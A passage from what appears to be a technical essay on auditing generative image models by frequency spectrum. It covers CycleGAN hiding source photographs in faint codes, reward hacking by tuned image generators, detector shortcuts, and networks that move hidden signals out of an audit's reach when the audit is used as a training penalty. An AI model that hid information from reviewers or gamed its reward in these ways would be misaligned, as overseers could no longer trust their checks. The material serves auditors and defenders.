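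This can be consistent with the earlier finding that discriminators overlook faint high frequencies, because a discriminator may respond strongly to some fine patterns and still miss small errors in how much power each frequency has. *On the Frequency Bias of Generative Models* describes an attempt to correct those errors by fine-tuning StyleGAN2 with an extra discriminator that received only the spectrum. For generated dogs, the accuracy of a program that detected fakes from their spectra fell from 92% to 66%, but the Fréchet inception distance, a measure of image quality, worsened from 7.4 to 12.1. For faces, detection accuracy fell only from 99% to 94%, so the errors were difficult to remove.

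Losses that compare an output with a target picture are also weak here. A squared-error loss on pixels is equivalent to the sum of the squared errors in the Fourier coefficients. If power falls as 1/f², leaving out a wave of 100 cycles per image adds one ten-thousandth as much to the loss as leaving out a wave of one cycle. A one-level code affects the loss even less than the picture's own fine detail does.

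### Low frequencies first, but frequencies of what?

Neural networks tend to learn low frequencies before high ones, which might seem to protect against hidden detail. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a six-layer network to reproduce a curve made of ten sine waves of 5 to 50 cycles each. The network matched the slow waves first, even when the fastest wave was ten times as strong as the slowest. Randomly disturbing the trained weights also degraded the fast waves most. Part of the researchers' explanation is that the size of the weights limits how sharply the network's output can vary, and the weights grow only gradually during training.

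But "frequency" here means how rapidly a network's output changes as its input changes. It doesn't mean spatial frequency in an image. Consider a function that adds up the pixels on the white squares of a checkerboard and subtracts those on the black squares:

f(x) = Σᵢ Σⱼ (−1)^(i+j) · xᵢⱼ

When the squares are one pixel wide, this function measures only the finest pattern the pixel grid can hold. But it is linear in the pixel values, so it varies very smoothly with the image. The tendency that Rahaman and colleagues found therefore gives no reason to expect a network to learn it late.

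The two kinds of frequency are somewhat related in practice. In *Spectral Bias in Practice*, Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021) measured spectral bias in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and found that it is sensitive to the low spatial frequencies that dominate natural images.

*On the Frequency Bias of Generative Models* tested spatial frequency directly by training generators to reproduce artificial pictures with equally strong content at about 10% and 80% of the highest frequency. Generators that enlarged the picture by interpolation learned the low band first, and those using bilinear interpolation struggled with the high band throughout training. Generators that inserted zeros learned both bands at about the same speed. On photographs of faces, generators tended to learn low frequencies first, which the paper attributes to the squared-error loss and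 the faintness of the high frequencies.

*Binned Spectral Power Loss for Improved Prediction of Chaotic Systems* (2025) gives a similar explanation, that gradient descent first makes the changes that reduce the loss most. This can't fully explain the sine-wave experiment, where the slow waves came first despite being weaker, but it fits the results for generated pictures. It also suggests that the protection would fail when a faint, fine pattern reduces the loss a lot, as CycleGAN's code did, because gradient descent would then favour learning it.

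Even if a network learns high frequencies late, it can still learn them, and developers often train for a long time, as Chu and colleagues did with CycleGAN. Rahaman and colleagues also found that high frequencies became easier to learn as they added petals to the flower-shaped curve on which they had placed their training data.

### Flaws in plain sight

Reviewers also miss some things they could see. The best evidence comes from studies in which people try to tell generated pictures from photographs. This task differs from looking for shortcuts, but it measures how well people notice visible signs that something is wrong.

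The largest of these studies, *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025), collected 749,828 answers from 50,444 people. In the main part, people correctly identified 76% of generated pictures and 74% of photographs. The researchers also varied the viewing time at random.

| Viewing time | Correct on generated pictures | Generated pictures that most viewers took for photographs |
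|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 72% | 43% |
| 5 seconds | 77% | 30% |
| 10 seconds | 80% | 25% |
| 20 seconds | 82% | 17% |
| Unlimited | 82% | 17% |

More time helped, but only up to a point. People seem to have looked mainly at bodies and faces: 61% of the written comments mentioned anatomy, while 21% mentioned objects that could not work, such as a guitar with slack strings or a backpack strap that merges into a jacket. When the researchers examined 218 of the harder pictures, they found faulty objects in 59% and faulty anatomy in 51%. The comparison is rough, since the comments were not limited to those pictures, but it suggests that reviewers who check only hands and faces will miss many faults.

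These pictures came from 2024 models, and the researchers chose the most convincing 450 of more than 3,000. They also left out pictures that over 90% of viewers got right. Accuracy depends heavily on such choices. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) found 54% accuracy among 165 people shown 120 deliberately difficult pictures. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025) found 62% over about 287,000 judgements, with landscapes the hardest. The three pictures people most often got wrong in that study were real photographs, so reviewers also raise false alarms.

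At the other end, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, found 85.2% accuracy among 1,664 adults who judged portraits made by July 2025 models. People using computers scored 3.65 percentage points higher than those using phones. Screen size could explain the difference, but people chose their own device, so it might also reflect differences between the two groups.

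Reviewers mark a picture down only for what they notice in the time they have, so the argument that they mark it down for what they see overstates how much they catch. However, a tuned generator often repeats its shortcuts, and a reviewer who accepts one oversaturated sky may object to a page of them.

### Magnification, stronger contrast and automated judges

Watermarks are a useful test of magnification because their makers hide them on purpose. *High-Capacity Robust Watermarking Technology for High-Resolution Images* (2026) reports that people can't see its watermark at normal size but can notice traces in some magnified pictures, especially along the edges of image blocks. At full strength, the watermark changes pixel values by less than about four grey levels (root-mean-square). The one-bit code described above changes them by half a level, so magnification alone would probably reveal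 it less often.

Inspecting magnified images also takes time. At 12 times its normal size, a picture 1,024 pixels wide fills about 18 screens on a 4K display. Few reviewers could inspect every sample this way, though they could inspect a handful of patches.

Contrast enhancement exposed CycleGAN's hidden code because the map was supposed to be flat. In a photograph of grass, the top octave might vary by 19 grey levels and a hidden code by half a level. Multiplying the contrast by ten enlarges both, so the grass still masks the code. Subtracting a clean copy would isolate the code, but a newly generated picture has none. Contrast enhancement therefore works best on skies, walls and other plain areas.

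Training can help people notice flaws that are visible but easy to overlook, though it can't help them see a pattern below the threshold of sight. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) tested analysts on real and generated pictures of people and found that training made them better at telling the two apart.

Automated judges have no such threshold, and the best now outperform people at spotting generated portraits. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, gave 19 models 198 of the portraits from the human study. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.8%, compared with 88.5% for people in their twenties, the best human age group. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 identified all 132 generated portraits, but also mislabelled 23% of the real photographs as generated.

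People made the two kinds of mistake almost equally often, while some models made one kind far more often than the other. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, caught only 9% of the portraits made by ChatGPT. When the researchers varied the four labelled examples that each model saw first, about one verdict in four changed at least once over six runs, partly because some models gave different answers even to identical prompts. The reasons models gave tended to match their verdicts whether or not the verdicts were right, so a reviewer can't rely on the explanation to check the answer.

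A judge of this kind is most useful if developers keep it out of training. Once its verdicts are part of the reward, a faint pattern that improves its verdict also raises the reward, and human reviewers are no more likely to see that pattern than before.

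## What a check of the frequency spectrum can and cannot reveal

Reviewers miss faint signals partly because of the limits of eyesight, which do not affect a computed spectrum. A *spectral audit* examines a model or its outputs by frequency to find shortcuts that reviewers miss by eye.

A *descriptive* audit compares the spectra of generated and real images. It can show that an unusual signal is present, but not that the score depends on it. A *causal* audit can show this dependence because it changes the images, usually by removing one frequency band, and measures whether the trained score or another network's output changes.

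### Six steps for a photograph-to-map system

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether CycleGAN hides source photographs in the maps it generates. The auditor has generator F, which turns a photograph x into a map, and generator G, which turns the map back into a photograph. The auditor also has test photographs paired with real maps of the same places. Bashkirova and colleagues used 3,292 such pairs.

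1. **Average the spectra.** Put the generated and real maps in the same size and file format. Then average the power |F(u, v)|² over all the maps in each set and over all directions, which leaves one curve of power against frequency per set. Keep the two-dimensional spectrum as well, because averaging over directions dilutes isolated peaks. In a 256-pixel image, about 400 coefficients lie near 0.25 cycles per pixel. Four peaks with ten times the power of their neighbours would raise the average there by only 9%.
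2. **Amplify the contrast.** Apply the same enhancement to generated and real maps and compare the plain areas. Utz and colleagues did this with microscope images and found a pattern in parts of a generated image that had looked empty.
3. **Remove one band at a time.** Filter a band out of the generated map, give the result to G, and measure how much the reconstruction error ‖G(F(x)) − x‖₁ rises. Filter real maps in the same way to see how much G's output changes when there is no hidden signal to lose.
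4. **Add noise.** Vary its strength and its smoothness, and record how far G's photograph moves each time.
5. **Recompress.** Save the maps as JPEGs at several quality settings, then repeat the spectrum and the reconstruction.
6. **Try to decode the source.** Train a new network to recover photographs from generated maps, and another to recover them from real maps. The second network shows how much anyone could guess from the layout. If the first does better on details that maps never show, such as roof colours, the generated maps contain extra information.

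The table gives the expected results for a hidden signal in the high band, the grid that upsampling leaves, and a harmless texture that G ignores.

| Step | Hidden signal | Upsampling grid | Harmless texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average spectrum | Extra power at high frequencies, often without sharp peaks | Peaks at the same frequencies in every map | Normal, or slightly raised |
| Amplified contrast | Texture that changes with the photograph | Regular grid, much the same on every map | Texture unrelated to the photograph |
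| Band removal | G loses details the map did not visibly show | Little change in G's output | Little change |
| Noise | Faint, rough noise destroys those details, and smooth noise does not | Gradual change | Gradual change |
| JPEG | The details disappear | Peaks weaken, but G's output changes little | Texture weakens, but G's output changes little |
| Decoding | Better from generated maps than from real ones | No better | No better |

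Chu and colleagues amplified the contrast, added noise and recompressed the maps, and all three results match the hidden-signal column. For the grid, *CO-SPY* (2025) averaged the spectra of 500 real and 500 synthetic images and found that JPEG compression greatly reduced the differences at high frequencies. A peak that fades after compression could therefore come from either a hidden signal or the grid, so the useful measurement is how G's photograph changes.

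### Where single steps mislead

The average spectrum works better for maps than for photographs, because maps have large plain areas. In the 256-pixel grey photograph considered earlier, the top octave had a standard deviation of about 19 grey levels. A code that picks between two adjacent levels would add less than 0.1% to the power in that octave, even if all the code's power fell there, and ordinary differences between photographs would hide such a small increase.

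Sensitivity to noise doesn't prove hiding either. Bashkirova and colleagues reasoned that without a hidden signal, the error should grow in proportion to the noise. But when the system turned video game frames into flat-coloured maps and back, the error rose quickly and levelled off at noise of about 10 grey levels, which suggests that the noise had destroyed a code. However, UNIT was also very sensitive in the opposite direction, from map to frame to map, where a detailed frame can show the map openly. On aerial photographs, MUNIT's overall sensitivity to noise was 687 and CycleGAN's was 251, yet replacing the map's colours with the official palette raised both systems' errors by almost the same amount.

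An auditor who tries only one strength of noise could draw the wrong conclusion, because changing the strength can reverse the result. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, tested a detection method that adds noise to a picture and measures how far a network's internal features move. The method assumes that the features move less for real photographs. For pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5, the area under the curve, where 0.5 is guessing, was 0.53 with noise of about 2.5 grey levels. It fell to 0.41 at 13 levels and 0.15 at 77 levels, because the features now moved less for the generated pictures.

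Removing a frequency band is a more direct test, but it can worsen a network's output simply by making the input unfamiliar, even if the band carried no message. Every generated map G has received contained the upsampling grid, so removing the grid might have this effect. Removing a similar amount of power from neighbouring frequencies gives a fair comparison. If the signal might be scattered across the spectrum, the staged search that found classifiers' shortcuts could replace a fixed list of bands.

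To measure how much an existing network depends on a frequency band, the filter must also come after training. Utz and colleagues filtered their generated microscope images during training as a remedy, so the second generator could not learn to use the removed band. Wu and colleagues describe StegAnomaly, a medical tool that makes use of this dependence. Its developers trained a network with cycle consistency on healthy brain scans. When they remove the high frequencies from the intermediate image, the errors in the reconstruction reveal abnormal structures.

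### Filtering and rescoring a tuned generator

A generator tuned on a reward model has no second generator to reconstruct anything, so the audit measures the reward instead. The auditor makes pictures with the tuned and untuned generators from the same prompts and starting noise, filters one band out of both sets, and scores everything again. If r is the reward and B is the filter, the part of the gain that depends on the band is

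D = [r(tuned) − r(B(tuned))] − [r(untuned) − r(B(untuned))]

where each r is an average over the pictures. Suppose tuning raises the average score from 21.0 to 24.0, and the filtered pictures score 20.6 and 21.4. The tuned pictures have lost 2.6 points and the untuned ones 0.4, so D is 2.2. About 73% of the three-point gain depended on the removed band.

The test needs the untuned generator as a baseline because filtering blurs every picture, and there may be good reasons for a reward model to score blurred pictures lower. The comparison isn't conclusive, since the tuned generator may have learned to draw better fur. Viewers should therefore compare the filtered and unfiltered pictures at a stated distance. If they can't tell the pictures apart but filtering lowers the score sharply, the evidence for a hidden shortcut is strong. If they see grain disappear, the shortcut was visible. A second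 reward model, kept out of training, would help show whether the detail raises only the first model's scores.

The auditor should also check how the reward model resizes its input. Many image networks first shrink the picture to 224 pixels across. For a picture 1,024 pixels wide, resizing with proper smoothing removes everything above about 0.11 cycles per pixel, so finer detail can't affect the score. Without that smoothing, aliasing can turn some of the finer detail into coarser patterns that remain in the smaller picture, so the auditor should apply the filter to the full-size picture.

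*Noise Hypernetworks* (2025) describes a good candidate for the test. After direct fine-tuning on differentiable rewards, the image generator SANA-Sprint produced pictures with drastic artefacts. The paper says these played "a huge role" in the higher scores, and its evidence is a set of example pictures. The tuned model's score on GenEval, which tests whether pictures contain what the prompt asked for, fell from 0.73 to 0.62 with four generation steps. Filtering the pictures and rescoring them would show how much of the reward came from the artefacts' fine detail.

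Kim and Sim's sharpness measurement can't replace this test, because a generator may not have learned to exploit a sharp reward.

### Real photographs with a generator's traces

Many detectors of AI-generated images are automated descriptive audits, and their errors show how a spectrum can mislead. Image compression that uses neural networks causes some of these errors. In *Frequency-Domain Analysis of Traces for the Detection of AI-based Compression*, Bergmann, Moussa and colleagues (2023) studied HiFiC, which stores a photograph as a short code and rebuilds it with a GAN generator. They compared the average spectra of 45 photographs before and after compression. The difference was a grid of peaks spaced one-sixteenth of a cycle per pixel apart, which they attribute to upsampling. Plain areas also had paired peaks.

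A network given only spectra used these traces to tell compressed patches from uncompressed ones with 96.4% accuracy. Blurring the patches removed most of the evidence from the spectrum, and shrinking them sharply reduced the network's accuracy. A version given pixels performed better on both blurred and shrunken patches.

In *Is JPEG AI going to change image forensics?*, Cannas, Mandelli and colleagues (2024) tested whether detectors of fake images mistake such photographs for generated ones, which Bergmann and colleagues had not done. Cannas's team compressed real photographs with JPEG AI, a neural format that became an international standard in February 2025, and gave them to nine detectors. At 0.12 bits per pixel, the strongest compression in the table, a one-megapixel photograph takes up about 15 kilobytes.

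| Real photographs | Average share called fake | Lowest of the nine detectors | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original format | 11% | 0% | 30% |
| JPEG AI, 1 bit per pixel | 28% | 0% | 97% |
| JPEG AI, 0.5 | 39% | 2% | 98% |
| JPEG AI, 0.25 | 56% | 6% | 99% |
| JPEG AI, 0.12 | 72% | 16% | 99% |

The averages are rough because each detector had its own set of test photographs, so the range matters more. At 1 bit per pixel, some detectors were unaffected, while one classified nearly every photograph as fake. The average spectra of the compressed photographs had peaks like those of generated images, though weaker. An auditor who finds a grid of peaks in the spectrum of a company's pictures therefore needs to know how the company stored them before attributing the grid to a generator.

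### Detectors that learn the file format

Ordinary JPEG compression tends to cause the opposite error. *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) examined GenImage, a large dataset for training detectors of generated images. Its real photographs are JPEG files, while its generated images are lossless PNG files. A detector could therefore do well by learning to recognise JPEG compression.

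Compressing the generated pictures made detectors classify many of them as real, but possibly only because it destroyed the generator's traces. So the researchers also ran uncompressed photographs of real faces, which have no such traces, through a detector trained on Midjourney's pictures.

| Format of the real faces | Correctly called real |
|---|---|
| PNG | 80.5% |
| JPEG, quality 95 | 94.8% |
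| JPEG, quality 90 | 98.9% |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 100% |

The faces were equally real in every row, so the detector was using compression as evidence of authenticity. It had learned a shortcut, like the pneumonia detector that recognised hospitals.

Image size was another cue. BigGAN's pictures, for example, are 128 pixels wide, while most of the photographs are several hundred, so resizing them to a common size leaves different traces. When Grommelt and colleagues matched both size and compression in the training data, a ResNet-50's average accuracy across the collection's generators rose from 71.7% to 82.7%, even though it trained on less than a quarter as many pictures.

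Format differences can also distort a test of robustness. Zhou and Wang tested a detection method that measures how well an autoencoder reconstructs each picture. Heavy JPEG compression seemed to improve detection, raising the area under the curve from 0.740 to 0.762. When they first saved every picture as a high-quality JPEG, so that both classes shared a format, the improvement halved, and nearly all of what remained came from BigGAN's pictures.

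Stability under recompression is reassuring only if the detector worked in the first place. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) re-encoded its test images in the WebP format. The scores of the paper's own detectors, which combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by up to 0.274. Its authors call this a shortcut. Five public detectors changed by no more than 0.07, but the best of them scored only 0.300 before re-encoding, so their scores had little room to fall.

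A fair comparison therefore needs real and generated pictures that match in more than subject. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) uses test collections in which the real and generated pictures are either all uncompressed or similar in JPEG quality. It also uses pictures generated from descriptions of the real ones. Such matching controls only for differences that someone has thought of, and *How Noise Benefits AI-generated Image Detection* (2025) points out that detectors can still overfit to unknown shortcuts after researchers suppress the known ones.

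### Frequency shortcuts and unseen generators

A detector can also learn a frequency pattern that really does come from a generator, but only from the one in its training data. *MaskSim* (Li, Bammey and colleagues, 2024) presents a detector that learns, for each generator, a reference spectrum and a mask that selects the frequencies most useful for detection. The version trained on Stable Diffusion 2 was 95.9% accurate on that model's images but only 55.4% accurate on those from DALL·E 2.

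Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-Aware Semantic Fusion with Gated Injection for AI-generated Image Detection*, call this tendency "frequency shortcut bias". They tested for it by masking random patches of the high-frequency bands during training. Accuracy fell slightly on generators in the training data and rose on others, as expected if the detector had relied too heavily on a few patterns. On Chameleon, a set of pictures chosen because people find them difficult, adding a frequency branch with this masking raised accuracy only from 81.8% to 83.1%, so frequency shortcuts seem to be one part of the problem.

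Their comparison of detectors on two collections, GenImage and Synthbuster, suggests another. Both collections include pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Detector | GenImage, all generators | Synthbuster, all generators | GenImage, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Synthbuster, Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPR | 77.2% | 50.0% | 78.6% | 51.8% |
| SAFE | 95.5% | 46.5% | 99.4% | 59.1% |
| DRCT | 89.5% | 84.8% | 95.0% | 86.6% |
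| Zhou and colleagues' detector | 96.7% | 94.3% | 99.6% | 96.4% |

SAFE's accuracy fell by 40 points on pictures from the same generator, so unfamiliar generators can't explain the whole drop. The collections also differ in how their pictures are stored. Synthbuster's real photographs are uncompressed, so a detector that relies on JPEG traces to identify real photographs would misclassify them. SAFE scored 9.9% on Synthbuster's DALL·E 3 pictures, far below guessing, which suggests that a cue it relied on indicated the wrong class.

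Recompression remains a weakness. *Beyond Natural Images* (2026) notes that many earlier detectors fall to nearly 50% accuracy on JPEGs of quality 95, which is very light compression. *Look Closer* (2026) reports that, on JPEG-compressed pictures from older generators, the frequency-based detector FreDect was 71% accurate for CycleGAN, 73% for StyleGAN2 and 50% for a separate collection of generated faces. The paper's own detector, which learns from small patches of the picture, scored 87%, 97% and 81%.

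The kind of picture also matters. *Beyond Natural Images* compared generated documents with generated photographs under the same settings and found that the average area under the curve was about seven points lower for documents. A spectrum that is normal for one kind of picture is therefore a poor baseline for another.

The hardest current test uses pictures that have circulated online. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 600 generated or edited images, many of them shared as evidence for claims about public events, and 638 real photographs. Ten detectors that work from the image alone averaged 58% balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. They caught 28% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 12% of the photographs. One of these detectors averaged 95% on eight other test collections but only 61% on this one.

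General-purpose models that combine language and vision did better, at 73% on average, and Gemini 3.8 Flash led with 79%. Part of their advantage may come from information about events, which an image's frequency spectrum does not contain. Kimi K3, one of these models, rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly because the sign had survived.

These detectors test whether a picture is generated, not whether its generator used a shortcut. But an auditor who compares average spectra can be misled by the same differences in compression, size and subject, and usually has far fewer pictures in which to notice them.

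### When the audit becomes a training target

A developer who finds an odd spectrum may want to penalise it in training. The new loss is L + μA, where A is the audit's measure and μ is its weight. Training will then lower A in whatever way is easiest. The network may stop hiding information, or it may hide it somewhere A doesn't measure. Since A falls in both cases, the auditor can no longer use it to tell which happened.

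Bashkirova and colleagues' results on video game frames show how this can make a remedy look better than it is. They tested both of their defences, added noise and the extra discriminator, for sensitivity to noise and for reliance on colours outside the official palette. Lower values are better in both columns.

| CycleGAN version | Sensitivity to noise | Rise in error after restoring palette colours |
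|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 447 | 27.4 |
| Trained with noise | 94 | 9.2 |
| Extra discriminator | 213 | 11.4 |

The version trained with noise did more than twice as well on the noise test as the version with the extra discriminator. Their scores on the palette test, which neither version had trained on, differed by only 2.2, much less than the standard deviations of about 7. Both versions still hid something. Training with noise had improved the noise test score more than it had reduced the hiding.

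Gao and colleagues saw something similar with portraits. Their network kept hiding detail after they added flips, colour changes and shifts to the training loop. Developers should therefore keep at least one test out of training. It should differ in kind from the penalty, because a network trained against one high-frequency filter could pass a slightly different filter by moving its signal to a lower band. Trying to decode the source is a good test because it doesn't assume where the signal lies.

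### Shortcuts that a spectrum misses

Generated images can lack the usual spectral artefacts (*Frequency-Domain AI-Generated Image Detection*, 2026), so a normal spectrum does not prove that a shortcut is absent.

An audit limited to the high band will also miss shortcuts at low frequencies. *DeRaDiff* (2026) describes reward hacking in diffusion models as drastic changes in contrast, vibrancy and colour. A uniform shift in colour changes only the constant term of each colour channel's spectrum, and many audits discard that term before analysis. An audit that kept it and checked each channel separately would catch the shift, but someone comparing images from before and after tuning would probably see it too.

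Shortcuts in the content of a picture are harder to detect from a spectrum. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that models tuned on human-preference rewards often fall into recurring styles and visual templates. When the reward is something a program can check, such as whether the requested objects are present, the backgrounds become simple or disappear. A missing background alters the spectrum because a blank wall has less fine detail than a street, but blur and a prompt that asks for a blank wall have similar effects. Hong and colleagues found that reward models often overlook malformed objects, and an extra arm has much the same frequencies as a normal one.

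The power spectrum also omits phase, and with it position. If a shape on a plain background moves a pixels across and b pixels down without leaving the frame, each Fourier coefficient becomes

F′(u, v) = F(u, v) · exp(−2πi(ua/M + vb/N))

Shifting an image multiplies its Fourier transform F by an exponential of magnitude 1, so the new transform F′ satisfies |F′|² = |F|² at every frequency. The network that learned to tell stars from moons by which corner of the image they were in relied on position. Moving a star into one of the moons' corners can therefore change the network's answer without changing the power spectrum. Removing one frequency band also helps little, because the remaining bands still show where the star is. An auditor could expose the shortcut immediately by moving the shapes and recording the network's labels, but would first have to suspect that the network relies on position.
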